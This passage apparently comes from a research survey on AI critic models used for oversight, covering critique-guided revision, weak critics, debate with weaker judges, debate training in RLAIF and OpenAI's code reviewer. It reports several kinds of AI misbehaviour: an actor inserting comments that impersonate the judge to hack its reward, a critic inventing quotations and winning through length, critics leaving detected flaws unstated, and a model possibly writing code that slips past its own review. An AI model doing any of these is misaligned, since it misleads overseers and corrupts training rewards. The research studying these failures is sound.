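Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the critiques improved the model's own summaries. Larger models improved their summaries by revising them, while small models gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. The model learned to score critiques from human judgments, so this is some early evidence that the critiques people judge to be better also lead to better revisions.

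The critiques clearly helped people, but they may not help the model more than extra attempts that use the same amount of compute. Although the results were noisy, writing eight new answers and keeping the best did about as well as choosing the best of several critiques and revising once. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best possibly did better than either.

#### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

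An overseer needs the critic to explain the flaws it detects. To measure how often a critic fails to do this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model picked the answer it considered less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism was chosen. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

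The first way picked better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. It also did better on logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension, so the gap depends on the task. The gap doesn't prove that the model knew of a specific flaw and failed to mention it. For example, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and expect a flaw without knowing where it is.

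This gap matters for the verdict rewards that Xi and colleagues, among others, added to critic training. A critic can earn these rewards by detecting that something is wrong, but an overseer who can't check a bare "incorrect" has to trust it. A refinement-based reward encourages the critic to say what is wrong, but in terms that help the actor rather than a person.

### Small critics and larger actors

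Several research teams present gains from small critics as progress on oversight. Xie and colleagues describe CTRL's help for GPT-4o as evidence for scalable oversight, and Yu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from RCO's small gains with a 70-billion-parameter actor. Xi and colleagues find it promising that their critics also worked on unfamiliar tasks.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests most directly whether a weaker model can help oversee a stronger one. It argues that a weak critic doesn't need to solve the problem or find every error, as long as it points the actor in a useful direction. A 3.8-billion-parameter critic advised a 14-billion-parameter actor on science questions from GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. On AIME's mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic advised an 8-billion-parameter actor.

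| Test | One answer | One revised answer | At least one of 16 answers right | At least one of 8 revised answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The last two columns are a fair comparison in terms of the actor's effort, because eight revised answers also require eight first answers. In that comparison, critiques helped on IFEval but not on AIME. The GPQA figures are hard to interpret because each question has only four options. Eight random guesses would include the right option 90% of the time, so a higher score may only mean that the actor's answers varied more. With a single answer, the gain on GPQA was about three questions out of 198.

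The experiment also had no condition in which the actor revised without a critique, and another result suggests that this omission matters. For IFEval, the researchers took critiques that had led the actor to turn a right answer into a wrong one and used them to revise other answers. With 16 attempts, those critiques still raised the score by 10 points, compared with 13 for ordinary critiques. Much of the benefit on IFEval therefore probably came from a second attempt or a general reminder to check the instructions.

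The paper then trained the actor to give, without critiques, the answers it would have given with them. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On a set of science questions it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. But choosing critiques by whether the revised answer was right requires an answer key, which an overseer lacks when a task is too hard to check.

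Results like these provide little evidence about supervising a much stronger system. Checkers and judge models scored the revisions, so no overseer had to use a critique to make a decision. The actors also cooperated, with no incentive to hide flaws or write answers that were hard to criticise.

Finally, the difference in ability between the critic and the model it critiqued was often small. GPT-4o solved far more CodeContests problems than the base model of CTRL's critic, but the two were nearly equal on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+. In the main RefCritic results, each critic started as a copy of its actor.

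### Critiques for a weaker judge

In oversight, the critic can be as strong as the actor, with a person or a weaker, trusted model making the decision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement without training any of the models. A strong model answered a question and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

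The judge's score is the F1 of its verdicts, averaged over right and wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table also shows how many problems each model solved alone.

| Actor and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by actor | Solved by judge | Judge's gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
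| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

(With simpler instructions, the third gain was 7.3 points.)

Where the critic helped, the judge approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. That is valuable if the verdicts are used as rewards, because approving a wrong answer trains the actor to repeat the mistake. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

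Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked far less once they had a critique to read, treating the critique itself as evidence.

A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), attributes the difference to the judge, which has to be above a certain level of ability. Five pairings are too few to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a critic can't make up for an overseer who is unable or unwilling to check its claims.

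### Rewarding the critic for the judge's verdict

A developer who wants a critic to influence a verdict can reward the critic based on that verdict. Debate training does this by having two models compete to convince a judge. Early attempts didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement.

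In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train an actor. They wanted to keep the actor from learning to fool the judge, the model that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Under ordinary RLAIF, the actor eventually learns to do this, especially if the judge is the weaker model.

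In their version, the actor solves a mathematics problem and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. The actor never revises its solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The actor's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. If six votes favour the actor, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A single stronger model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both.

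#### What debate changed

Without a critic, the actor's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The actor learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the actor didn't develop this behaviour, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
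|---|---|
| Judge model, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge model, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with an answer key. This estimate is rough because the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

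The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It found real gaps in solutions but also criticised trivial ambiguities in the questions. Early in training it often confirmed that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

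With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the actor had misread the question. The judge often accepted these critiques. Letting the actor reply made the judge more reliable and raised the actor's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't expect the critic to be honest. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, they compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer keeps only the actor's first answer, so a lie by the critic does no harm if the actor still learns to solve problems correctly. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The method uses the critic to train a better actor, but doesn't produce a critic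 that an overseer could rely on afterwards.

#### Three rewards compared

A critic would be more useful to an overseer if it were rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whichever it is. The table compares this reward with the debate reward and with the final-answer reward that Xi and colleagues used. For simplicity, the table covers only cases where the judge's votes are unanimous.

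| Outcome | Final-answer reward | Debate reward | Reward for a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, judge rejects it, actor can't fix it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, judge accepts it, actor fixes it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, judge rejects it, actor keeps it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, judge accepts it, actor keeps it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final-answer reward doesn't depend on the judge, and the debate reward encourages the critic to mislead the judge about a right answer. Only the reward in the last column encourages what an overseer needs.

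Kenton and colleagues tried this third reward, using an answer key to decide which verdicts were right. They trained the critic on solutions from a fixed actor, and its reward rose, but slowly. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. So the critic could learn which solutions were wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky and colleagues also found that the result depends on the overseer as well as the critic.

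### The case for rewarding revisions anyway

Supporters of refinement-based rewards reasonably reply that a developer can measure improvement but can't reliably measure the quality of a critique. Xie and colleagues make this argument for CTRL, where anyone with a set of tests can see whether the revised program works. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty judging critiques, and warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

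The debate experiments strengthen this argument by showing that a critic that addresses the judge can win with bold type, false quotations or length. In RCO, the judge model sees only the first answer and the revision, so the critic can't influence it with rhetoric. The critic earns a reward only by changing the actor's answer in a way that the judge prefers.

This reply is convincing for tasks that have a checker, but those are the tasks where an overseer needs the least help. Without a checker, someone still has to decide whether the revision is better than the first answer. If the work is too hard for the overseer, that decision may be no easier than judging the critique. A critic could then learn to recommend changes that only look like improvements, as RCO's critic did when it asked for details of how a steel chair was made.

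A developer could get around this by training the critic on problems with a checker and using it on problems without one. CTRL's critic, trained only on code, was fairly good at choosing between answers on other subjects, so some of what it learned carries over. But the critic made those choices itself, so this didn't test whether its critiques help people judge answers. A direct test would ask people to judge proposed answers to hard problems whose correct answers the researchers know. People would get critiques from a critic trained on revisions, critiques from one trained on preferences, or no critiques. The researchers would measure how often people correctly accept or reject the answers.

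### Code review at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues give the most detailed account of a critic in everyday use, OpenAI's code reviewer. They found that it caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run programs. Earlier reviewers had mostly seen only the changed lines. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

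The reviewer also checks code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely, and programmers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, it still found many of the serious problems, but it got worse faster on Codex's code than on human code. That test included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't show what both reviewers missed.

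Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model for different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues therefore watch for signs that the model is learning to write code that gets past its own review. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human code. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But if the model writes a bug and then misses it in review, it makes no comment about the bug, so the share of comments that programmers act on wouldn't fall. The researchers also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.
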